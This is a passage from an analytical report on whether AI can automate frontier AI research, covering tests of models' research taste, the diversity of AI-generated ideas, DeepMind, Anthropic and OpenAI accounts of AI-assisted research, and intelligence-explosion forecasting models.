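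*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, enough to reduce the margin of error from 10 points to about 3. However, its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores, so a proposal labeled sound may still be unimportant.

Models made some of their mistakes on TASTE because, when two proposals answered the same question, they tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right about only 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. This fits Wolf's complaint that developers want obedient assistants, and it suggests that part of the weakness comes from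 later training rather than from learning from ordinary human text.

The models also seem to give novelty too little weight. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but almost not at all with the models' own preferences. The models mostly preferred the proposals they rated as more important, and those ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23.

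### Whether expert agreement measures exceptional judgement

TASTE contains very few excellent proposals. The researchers who labeled its 50 proposals gave only two a score of 5 and six a score of 4. The test therefore mostly measures whether models can tell weak proposals from decent ones, which is easier than recognizing exceptional research.

The labels also partly reflect conventional opinion. Baig and colleagues chose filters that increased agreement, which tends to exclude ideas that divide experts, including rare insights that would lose a majority vote. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the test partly measures how well models predict that person's taste. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

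Models that scored low by disagreeing with the researchers are unlikely to have better judgement than them, because swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The researchers also tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel and harder to complete, so they were not simply favouring conventional ideas.

Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial in December 2025. From 40 AI-written proposals, they chose the two they thought best and entered them in the selection for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74, and the other ranked last. People can evidently find AI proposals that match typical human ones, but the same people also chose the proposal that ranked last.

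### Predicting citations

A test could avoid relying on experts' opinions by using what happened to papers after publication. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) measures research taste by how well models predict *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, ranked by their citations per month over the first 15 months. A model reads short descriptions of two papers' approaches, without the results, and picks the project a researcher should pursue. Many such choices produce a ranking, and the model's score is the correlation between that ranking and the one based on citations.

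Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when instructed to predict citations. Longer descriptions of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when given the papers' introductions and methods sections, but those sections often discuss the results.

Citations are a weak measure of an idea's quality because famous authors and expensive experiments attract them too. *TastyBench* also includes only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it can't show whether a model recognizes ideas that will fail. It didn't test any people either, and they might have done just as badly. At NeurIPS, reviewers' scores for accepted papers had almost no correlation with citations over the next seven years, though their scores for rejected papers did predict citations. Human reviewers therefore seem better at telling weak papers from average ones than at telling good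 papers from great ones.

### Training models to judge

Models can get much better at judging research ideas by training on known results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues asked models which of two competing methods from AI papers would do better on a set of standard tests. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and other leading models of 2025 did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with help from a system that looked up related papers, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. At least one idea in each new pair was too recent to have been in the model's training data.

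On 45 harder pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4%, while a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. But the system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, so it had not simply memorized results.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from papers a kind of judgement that experts find difficult. But the skill is narrower than research taste, because predicting which of two methods will score higher does not show whether either was worth developing.

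*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader attempt, in which a judge model was trained on 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one highly cited and the other rarely cited. The judge outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, including on later papers and fields absent from its training data. It then supplied the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas. Because that reward is based on citations, the second model could learn to propose fashionable projects rather than important ones.

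Models may be improving faster at the smaller decisions within a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), as summarized by the website jc-aiwiki, includes a test based on 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. A judge preferred the next step proposed by Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to the researcher's 51% of the time, and the one proposed by Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that models are getting better at catching mistakes, but not that they choose better than researchers overall.

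### How varied AI ideas are

Even an excellent judge can only choose from the ideas it receives. Individual AI ideas can look impressive. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* summarizes a 2024 Stanford study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which experts rated research proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel and slightly less feasible than proposals by human researchers. When researchers carried out some of the ideas in a follow-up study, ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their lead. Claude was also less convincing at judging proposals than at writing them.

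Ideas that each look novel can still resemble one another. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave five AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. All but the simplest system could also search for other papers. They ran each system on five different language models and generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader* describes an earlier version of the paper, with 37,802 ideas and similar findings.

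To compare ideas, Tang and Yang used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. They then measured the distances between them:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
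| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were less varied than human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. Using several different models increased the variety only a little. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the human figure. This supports the earlier assumption that many AI attempts at a problem are far from independent.

The difference in variety is only 7.5%, though, and some of the other comparisons are biased in favour of people. The human papers in the last three rows had to cite only one of the five starting papers, and researchers often cite work on other subjects, so some of these papers were bound to be further away. Covering next year's common topics is as much a sign of following the field as of originality. The citation score is even weaker evidence, because human papers are scored by their own citations and AI ideas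 by the average citations of the 20 most similar papers. That average has a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations.

Most of the models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced ideas whose citation scores matched those of human papers, but those ideas were the least varied of all. Reinforcement learning similarly narrowed the range of problems that Yue and colleagues' models could solve.

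The most relevant finding for frontier research is that about 90% of the AI ideas used a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. Giving a model five papers on one topic encourages it to keep their question, so the 10.5% may understate what models can do. Still, the result suggests that models vary methods much more readily than they think of new problems.

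AI ideas are less varied outside research too. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than people's in all five of its datasets, which included business ideas and new uses for everyday objects. Both models are old, however, and training may be able to widen the range of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to produce more original research proposals. After training, the proposals were spread more evenly across seven kinds of research approach, and the model's score rose from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 means using all seven equally. Part of the gain came from exposing the model to unfamiliar choices early in training.

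### Whether AI does best on familiar subjects

If models depend on what people have already written, AI research should be better in crowded parts of the literature. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), a working paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, tested this on 981 economics papers written by AI agents and 41 written by people. The papers came from a University of Zurich project that uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to compare papers in pairs and turns the results into chess-style ratings.

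To measure how crowded a paper's surroundings were, Zampa compared its abstract with about 1.7 million other economics abstracts and took the 100 most similar. If *s* is the similarity between two abstracts, with 1 meaning identical, the measure is

support = average of exp((*s* − 1)/*τ*)

where *τ* sets how quickly the weight falls as abstracts become less similar. At *τ* = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37, and one with 0.7 for only 0.05.

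For AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a rating 45 points higher, enough to raise the chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to 56%. For human papers, the rating difference was 11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But familiarity explains little of the quality gap between AI and human papers, because the human papers, all from leading journals, were rated 480 points higher on average.

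The AI judge might simply prefer familiar subjects. Zampa replies that such a preference should have helped human papers in crowded areas too. But with only 41 human papers, the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from −34 to +56 points, which includes the 45 points found for AI papers. The data therefore can't rule out that the judge favours familiar subjects equally in both groups. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive and recommends repeating the test with human judges and a wider range of human papers.

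## What AI laboratories report about their own pace

In tests, models have been better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. At leading AI laboratories, AI now does much of the ordinary work while people set most of the research directions. The laboratories' own figures are therefore evidence of how much this arrangement speeds up research.

### The case for patient engineering

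In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI may be able to automate its own development without having original ideas. He writes that most progress comes from researchers scaling up a working system's data or computing power, fixing what breaks and scaling up again. In his account, ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and the rest is mostly "meat and potatoes" engineering. Clark thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but that even uncreative systems could keep improving themselves, though more slowly. He therefore accepts much of the first premise and rejects the fourth.

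Clark's evidence is a set of benchmarks on which AI has improved quickly:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench) | 2% (2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% (2024) | 95.5% (2025) |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% (2024) | 64.4% (2026) |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 2.9 times (2025) | 52 times (2026) |
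| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | 12 hours (2026) |

Based on these trends, Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark did not expect this in 2026 but thought a demonstration on a smaller model was possible within a year or two.

In each of these tests, someone other than the AI chose the goal and decided what counted as success, so the tests provide little evidence about how well AI can choose research directions. AI was also still well behind people on PostTrainBench, one of the more realistic tasks, where the best agents scored 25 to 28% at fine-tuning small models, compared with 51% for the versions laboratory staff produced.

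Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. That ratio describes effort, whereas the first premise is about value. If rare ideas account for much of the long-run gain, much of that gain would still depend on people even if AI automated 99% of the effort. Clark's argument is therefore strongest over a few years, while the field can keep building on ideas it already has.

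### Google DeepMind's two accounts

DeepMind has published the most direct evidence so far against a speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

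By September, AI was making 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. But only 11.9% of the requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The widely quoted figure that about 88% of changes need a person to steer or contribute comes from subtracting this percentage from 100. It includes both changes that took three short corrections and changes that a person mostly designed, so it does not measure how much of the work people do.

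In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

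The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. AI could be a major factor without accelerating progress if each new gain takes more work than the last and progress would have slowed without AI. A company can also develop several versions at the same time, so releasing four models in five weeks does not mean that capability is rising faster.

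The explanations for Gemini 4's success are harder to reconcile, because in October DeepMind credited computing power and investment. Several factors can matter at once, but neither report of the interview gives a figure for AI's contribution. The two accounts are only a few weeks apart, which is too little time for a new way of doing research to have produced those models. The October findings are therefore better evidence about DeepMind's pace.

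Google had reasons to favour each account. Its safety framework treats both the acceleration and the automation of AI research as critical capability levels, which call for stronger safeguards, so finding no significant acceleration is convenient for the company. By November, DeepMind also needed to show that it was catching up. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that DeepMind had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

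Attracting investors is another reason for laboratories to emphasize self-improvement. In Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, calls self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". Sekhon also admitted that AI revenue does not yet justify the industry's spending, according to The Next Web.

### Anthropic's account

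Anthropic's June 2026 account, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, makes the same argument about patient engineering and adds internal data:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.
- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.
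- On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

Anthropic also reports results from its automated alignment researchers, the agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, working for a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

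Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends, but it did not measure what share of directional decisions they still make. Its account uses the phrase "single-digit fraction" in a hypothetical where people spend most of their time on the small fraction of work that consists of setting directions, and Claude does the rest, so each person can steer much more work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* misreads this as people making only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions.

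Anthropic came closest to a measurement when it tested whether models choose better next steps than researchers who had taken a wrong turn. The test covers small decisions within a research session, not the choice of what to study.

Anthropic argues that Claude would keep accelerating research even if it never developed good research taste. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a limit to this effect. If a fraction *h* of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, then

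overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With an eightfold speed-up of everything else, the human share makes a large difference:

| Share of work still at human speed | Speed-up if the rest is 8 times as fast | Limit if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The human share includes checking work as well as setting directions, and Anthropic says reviewing code has already become a bottleneck. The table also omits time spent waiting for experiments to run, which faster programming does not shorten.

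As evidence that AI is improving faster, Anthropic notes that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles about every four months, instead of every seven. Claude models could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, so growth was faster in the year when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these examples don't suggest that AI-written code caused an acceleration.

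Anthropic benefits from impressive figures because it sells Claude as a programming tool. When it published these, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, Fortune reported. Evidence of rapid self-improvement also supports its case for giving the world a way to slow or pause AI development. But Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below what its staff estimated.

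### OpenAI's automated training run

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from what the company called a "fairly under-specified prompt". Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. According to The Decoder, a researcher told Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training program and check that it was running correctly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this, and that an automated researcher now seemed "pretty close".

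Another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol itself. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job, which Liu estimated would have taken two researchers about two extra weeks. Saving a month of skilled work with one prompt is a substantial achievement, but adapting an existing training method is very different from inventing a better one, which Sol failed to do in Epoch AI's test. The Luna run also fell short of the demonstration Clark had in mind, because Sol took over only after pre-training and the model it trained was not its successor.

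OpenAI also scored Sol on a new internal index of self-improvement, built from tasks such as debugging research systems, speeding up training code and improving another model. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. This is evidence that Sol is better at those tasks, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research is moving.

OpenAI published these results while promoting Sol, which it sells to programmers. It had also publicly set a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, so it had a reason to present the Luna run as a step towards one.

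### Code, tokens and staff estimates

Laboratories like to report how much code AI writes because it is easy to count. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024. Despite this increase, DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its research. The amount of code can be a poor measure of research progress, since a model can write thousands of lines for an experiment that was not worth running, while testing an important idea may take only a few.

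AI also makes it practical to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not bring Anthropic's research forward by four years.

Token counts are an even less direct measure of progress because they show only how much AI a laboratory used. A failed project can use as many tokens as a successful one. OpenAI said that daily token output per active researcher more than doubled with Sol. Over six months, the share of its computing power used for internal programming with AI grew a hundredfold, which is possible only if it started at 1% or less. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures do not directly measure research progress.

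Staff can take the value of their work into account, but they may misjudge how much AI helps. METR (2026) measured how long open-source programmers took to complete tasks with and without AI in late 2025. Those who had been in an earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true benefit could be much higher for the people and tasks missing from the trial, so the result does not refute Anthropic's poll. But METR had also found that programmers' own estimates of the benefit can be quite unreliable.

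Even if each person does produce four times as much, AI would not necessarily improve four times as fast. Much of the extra output might be less important work or waiting for review.

### What laboratories could measure instead

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March. They keep benchmarks and staff surveys, but want laboratories to combine them with other measures that would make up for their weaknesses. Several would help show whether research has accelerated and who directs it:

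| Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Whether AI development is becoming more efficient | Does not identify the cause |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results | Expensive, and depends on the people's skill |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Says little about the quality of the work |
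| AI's role in major decisions | Whether people still set the directions | Relies on subjective judgements |
| Defects in AI's work | How much checking it needs | Flaws in research may appear only years later |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing them | May stay high until automation is complete |

The first metric comes closest to measuring research progress. If a laboratory normally halves the computing power needed for a given score every year, and then starts halving it every six months, its methods are probably improving faster. But the laboratory would still have to rule out other causes. For example, some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales, so a laboratory that only increased its computing power could appear to have discovered better methods. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network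 at 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

AI's role in major decisions is the most relevant metric for Clark's argument, because it would show whether people still choose which training runs to start and how to divide computing power between teams. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers about that role whenever they approve such a decision, including whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A laboratory where AI writes 90% of the code but proposes none of the training runs differs greatly from one where people mostly approve AI's proposals.

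AI companies have little reason to publish information about their own pace, since it could reveal their strategy. They readily share strong benchmark results but may leave out weak ones. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals.

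## What research quality changes in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Several forecasters have tried to estimate what will happen when AI both chooses research directions and carries out the research. The dates they forecast depend heavily on how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than ordinary ones do, and on how soon AI will choose experiments as well as the best researchers do.

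The most detailed of these forecasts is the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The same group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model first predicts the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. The original version extrapolated METR's *time horizon*, the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a programming staff.

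In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Under these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

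Next, AI improves at research taste until it matches the top human researcher. At that point it is a *superhuman AI researcher*, and the company no longer needs human researchers. From then on AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually every intellectual task.

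The same two equations apply throughout:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × research effort

*S* is software efficiency, or how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of training compute. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, a laboratory that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

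Experiment throughput depends on programming labour and experiment compute, both with diminishing returns. A hundred times as many programmers provide only ten times as much effective labour, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Ten times as much experiment compute provides about 4.5 times as much effective compute.

Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it has no such penalty. If one laboratory's experiments are each worth 3.7 times as much as another's, the second laboratory has to run 3.7 times as many experiments in the same time to keep up, which takes about 7.5 times the experiment compute and 14 times the programmers.

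### How far ahead the best researchers are

The figure of 3.7 is the model's original estimate of the gap between a median researcher and one at the 99.9th percentile. The evidence for it is thin and comes mainly from a survey of 12 people. Their answers fit the model's assumption that taste is lognormal, since each step up in rarity multiplied taste by about the same factor. *AI 2027* had used a gap of about three. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland raised the estimate to 4 in August because of unpublished tests of research taste by P-Zero Research. Halstead chose 4.35.

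Physicists' citation records give a similar figure. With the spread that Sinatra and colleagues fitted, a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has a *Q* about 4.1 times the median. However, *Q* covers more than taste, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

To get the taste of a whole laboratory, the AI Futures Model takes the average over its researchers. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of log taste is ln(3.7)/3.09, or 0.42. The average of a lognormal distribution is *e*^(0.42²/2) times its median, or about 1.09. Setting the human average to 1 gives:

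- 0.91 for a workforce of AI researchers with median taste (1/1.09).
- 1.12 for a laboratory that keeps the better half of its people and replaces the rest with this AI.
- 3.4 for a workforce of AI researchers with top taste (3.7/1.09).

On this account, a laboratory loses very little by relying on ordinary researchers, because the best are too few to raise the average much.

A survey of laboratory researchers conducted for *AI 2027* suggests a much larger loss. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used the survey to estimate how much more productive a laboratory would be if top researchers replaced its median ones. He first used a factor of 2.5, then corrected the calculation after a commenter pointed out that 2.5 was the gain over a real laboratory and that the gain over a laboratory of median researchers was 6.25.

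Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 implies that a real laboratory is 2.5 times as productive as one where everyone is median, while the averaging method implies it is only 1.09 times as productive. The estimates probably differ because the best people in a real laboratory choose directions for everyone else, so their taste affects far more experiments than their own. One of the model's developers said they meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time.

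### When ordinary AI researchers still speed up research

AI researchers with median taste can still accelerate progress if they are numerous or fast enough. How much they help depends on the limit that experiment compute imposes. The AI Futures Model calculates throughput as

throughput = [*a* × compute^(−0.155) + (1 − *a*) × labour^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155)

where compute and labour are relative to today's, after diminishing returns. If compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise throughput above *a*^(−1/0.155). The developers are very unsure of this limit, and their 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times today's throughput. The table below uses limits of 20 (*a* = 0.63) and 2 (*a* = 0.90). It counts extra speed in full but takes the square root of the number of workers, and gives the resulting research effort relative to today's:

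| AI workforce compared with today's staff | Median taste, limit 20 | Top taste, limit 20 | Median taste, limit 2 | Top taste, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number and speed | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 times as many, 10 times as fast | 3.5 | 13 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| A million times as many, 10 times as fast | 7.8 | 29 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 18 | 68 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

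With the higher limit, a hundred times as many median researchers working ten times as fast do slightly more than today's number of top researchers working at ordinary speed. No number of median researchers can match those top researchers with the lower limit. The scarcer experiment compute is, the more a laboratory gains from having better researchers compared with having more of them.

If a real laboratory is 2.5 times as good as an all-median one because its best people choose the experiments, replacing everyone with median AI would reduce its taste to 0.4 instead of 0.91. With a limit of 2, research would be slower than today even with unlimited labour. With a limit of 20, the company would need about 300 times as many workers to keep its present pace.

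But if a company's best people keep choosing the experiments and AI carries them out, the laboratory can run more experiments without losing any research taste, as long as people can keep up with the results.

### When better taste is enough for a singularity

Once AI has replaced human researchers, improvements in its research taste can feed back into its own development. Kokotajlo and colleagues define a *taste-only singularity* as the case in which each doubling of research effort takes less time than the last, without more compute or programming labour.

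Suppose each doubling of software efficiency brings *m* doublings of research taste. Taste then grows as *S*^*m*, and the equation for software efficiency becomes

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*)

Growth accelerates if *m* is greater than *β*, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and slows if *m* is smaller. Each doubling of research effort takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before.

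A moderate difference in how fast taste improves determines whether the forecast is an explosion or a slowdown. In *AI 2027*, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, which implies that *m* is about twice *β*. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, which implies that *m* is about 0.8 times *β*. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at the *AI 2027* rate and 13 years at the newer one.

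Doublings got faster in 38% of the developers' simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. Simulations without faster doublings can still reach superintelligence because computing power keeps growing. With Lifland's settings, the median time from an automated coder to superintelligence was about five years.

The model measures AI's progress in standard deviations of human ability, so each standard deviation AI gains is worth more if the best researchers are much better than the median. With the model's other settings unchanged, raising the gap between them from 3.7 to about 5.2 would turn the median case into a singularity. A larger gap makes ordinary AI less useful, but it also makes an explosion more likely if AI keeps improving.

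### Whether quantity can replace quality

In Forethought's model, Davidson converts better researchers into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. For illustration, Davidson assumes that making every researcher one standard deviation better would speed up progress 1.5-fold, as much as tripling the number of researchers. An improvement of three standard deviations would then speed up progress 3.4-fold, as much as having 27 times as many researchers.

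Davidson doesn't believe the conversion holds literally for a genius, whom perhaps no number of average people could match. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that adding more people always helps by the same proportion. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel, since most of the "extra people" in the model really represent smarter AI. That may work for a forecast about AI that keeps getting smarter, but it is little help in predicting what an enormous number of AI researchers could do if they stayed ordinary.

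Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe what might happen to them. People and AI agents are both picking apples, which stand for improvements to an algorithm. Agents are fast and cheap but can reach only the share *λ* of the apples that hang low enough. If *x* is spending and *r* is the rate at which a dollar finds unpicked apples, with H for humans and A for agents, then

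apples remaining = *λ* *e*^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) *e*^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as cheaply as people do. Spending the same amount on either one alone leaves:

| Spending | Apples left by agents | Apples left by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% |

Agents make much more progress than people at first, but once they have found the easy improvements, running more of them achieves nothing. In this example, the best plan is to spend the first 0.22 on agents and the rest on people. The agents' gains are permanent, but they don't change the proportional rate at which people find further improvements. Progress therefore jumps when a company releases a better agent, then returns to its usual speed.

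This makes an agent's value hard to add up. In April, Cunningham and Shetty estimated in one passage that agents could contribute as much as a week of professional work, and in another around a month, but running an agent twice would not double that. They give the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose agent tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed them all, but didn't consider them ground-breaking.

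The AI Futures Model can't produce this pattern because it describes the state of research with a single number, software efficiency, which any researcher, however ordinary, can keep raising with enough effort. The apple-picking model also represents which improvements remain. Some ideas in it stay out of reach however many agents look for them, so it comes closer to the argument that a large amount of ordinary ability does not automate frontier research.

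However, agents are becoming able to solve harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao's description of AI "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in mathematics. Within months, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. Fable 5 also closed most of the gap to the human record in the nanoGPT speedrun, where the AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty list had saved only about 1% each. A useful apple-picking forecast would therefore need to estimate how fast agents' reach grows, which Cunningham and Shetty's model explores only in outline.

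In that outline, picking apples makes the next generation of agents taller. Growth sustains itself without people if

(density of apples at the agents' present height) × (height gained per apple) > 1

If many of the next advances are ones AI agents can find, the agents will make progress without human help. Once those run out, progress stops until people find a new direction. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with agents well below the level of the best researchers and then stall, or begin only after one human idea opens up a new area of research.

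### Whether computing power sets the pace

Some forecasts give little weight to how good AI researchers are or how many there are. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how hard ideas are to find. Adding many AI researchers then makes no difference unless experiment compute also grows. This assumption rules out an explosion from better software alone, so the forecast can't be evidence against one.

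Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* focuses on research labour instead. Its central quantity is *r*, the returns to software research. Progress accelerates after full automation only if *r* is above 1, and *r* falls as easy ideas run out and as more researchers duplicate each other's work.

The need for compute to run experiments can greatly reduce *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that a laboratory's compute grows at an annual rate of about 1.3, its labour at 0.85 and its software efficiency at 1.1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, total input grows at about 1.15, and *r* is 1.1/1.15, or roughly 0.96. In a software-only explosion, AI improvements add labour but not chips. Only the labour third of the input then grows, so *r* falls to about 0.3, far too low for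 progress to accelerate.

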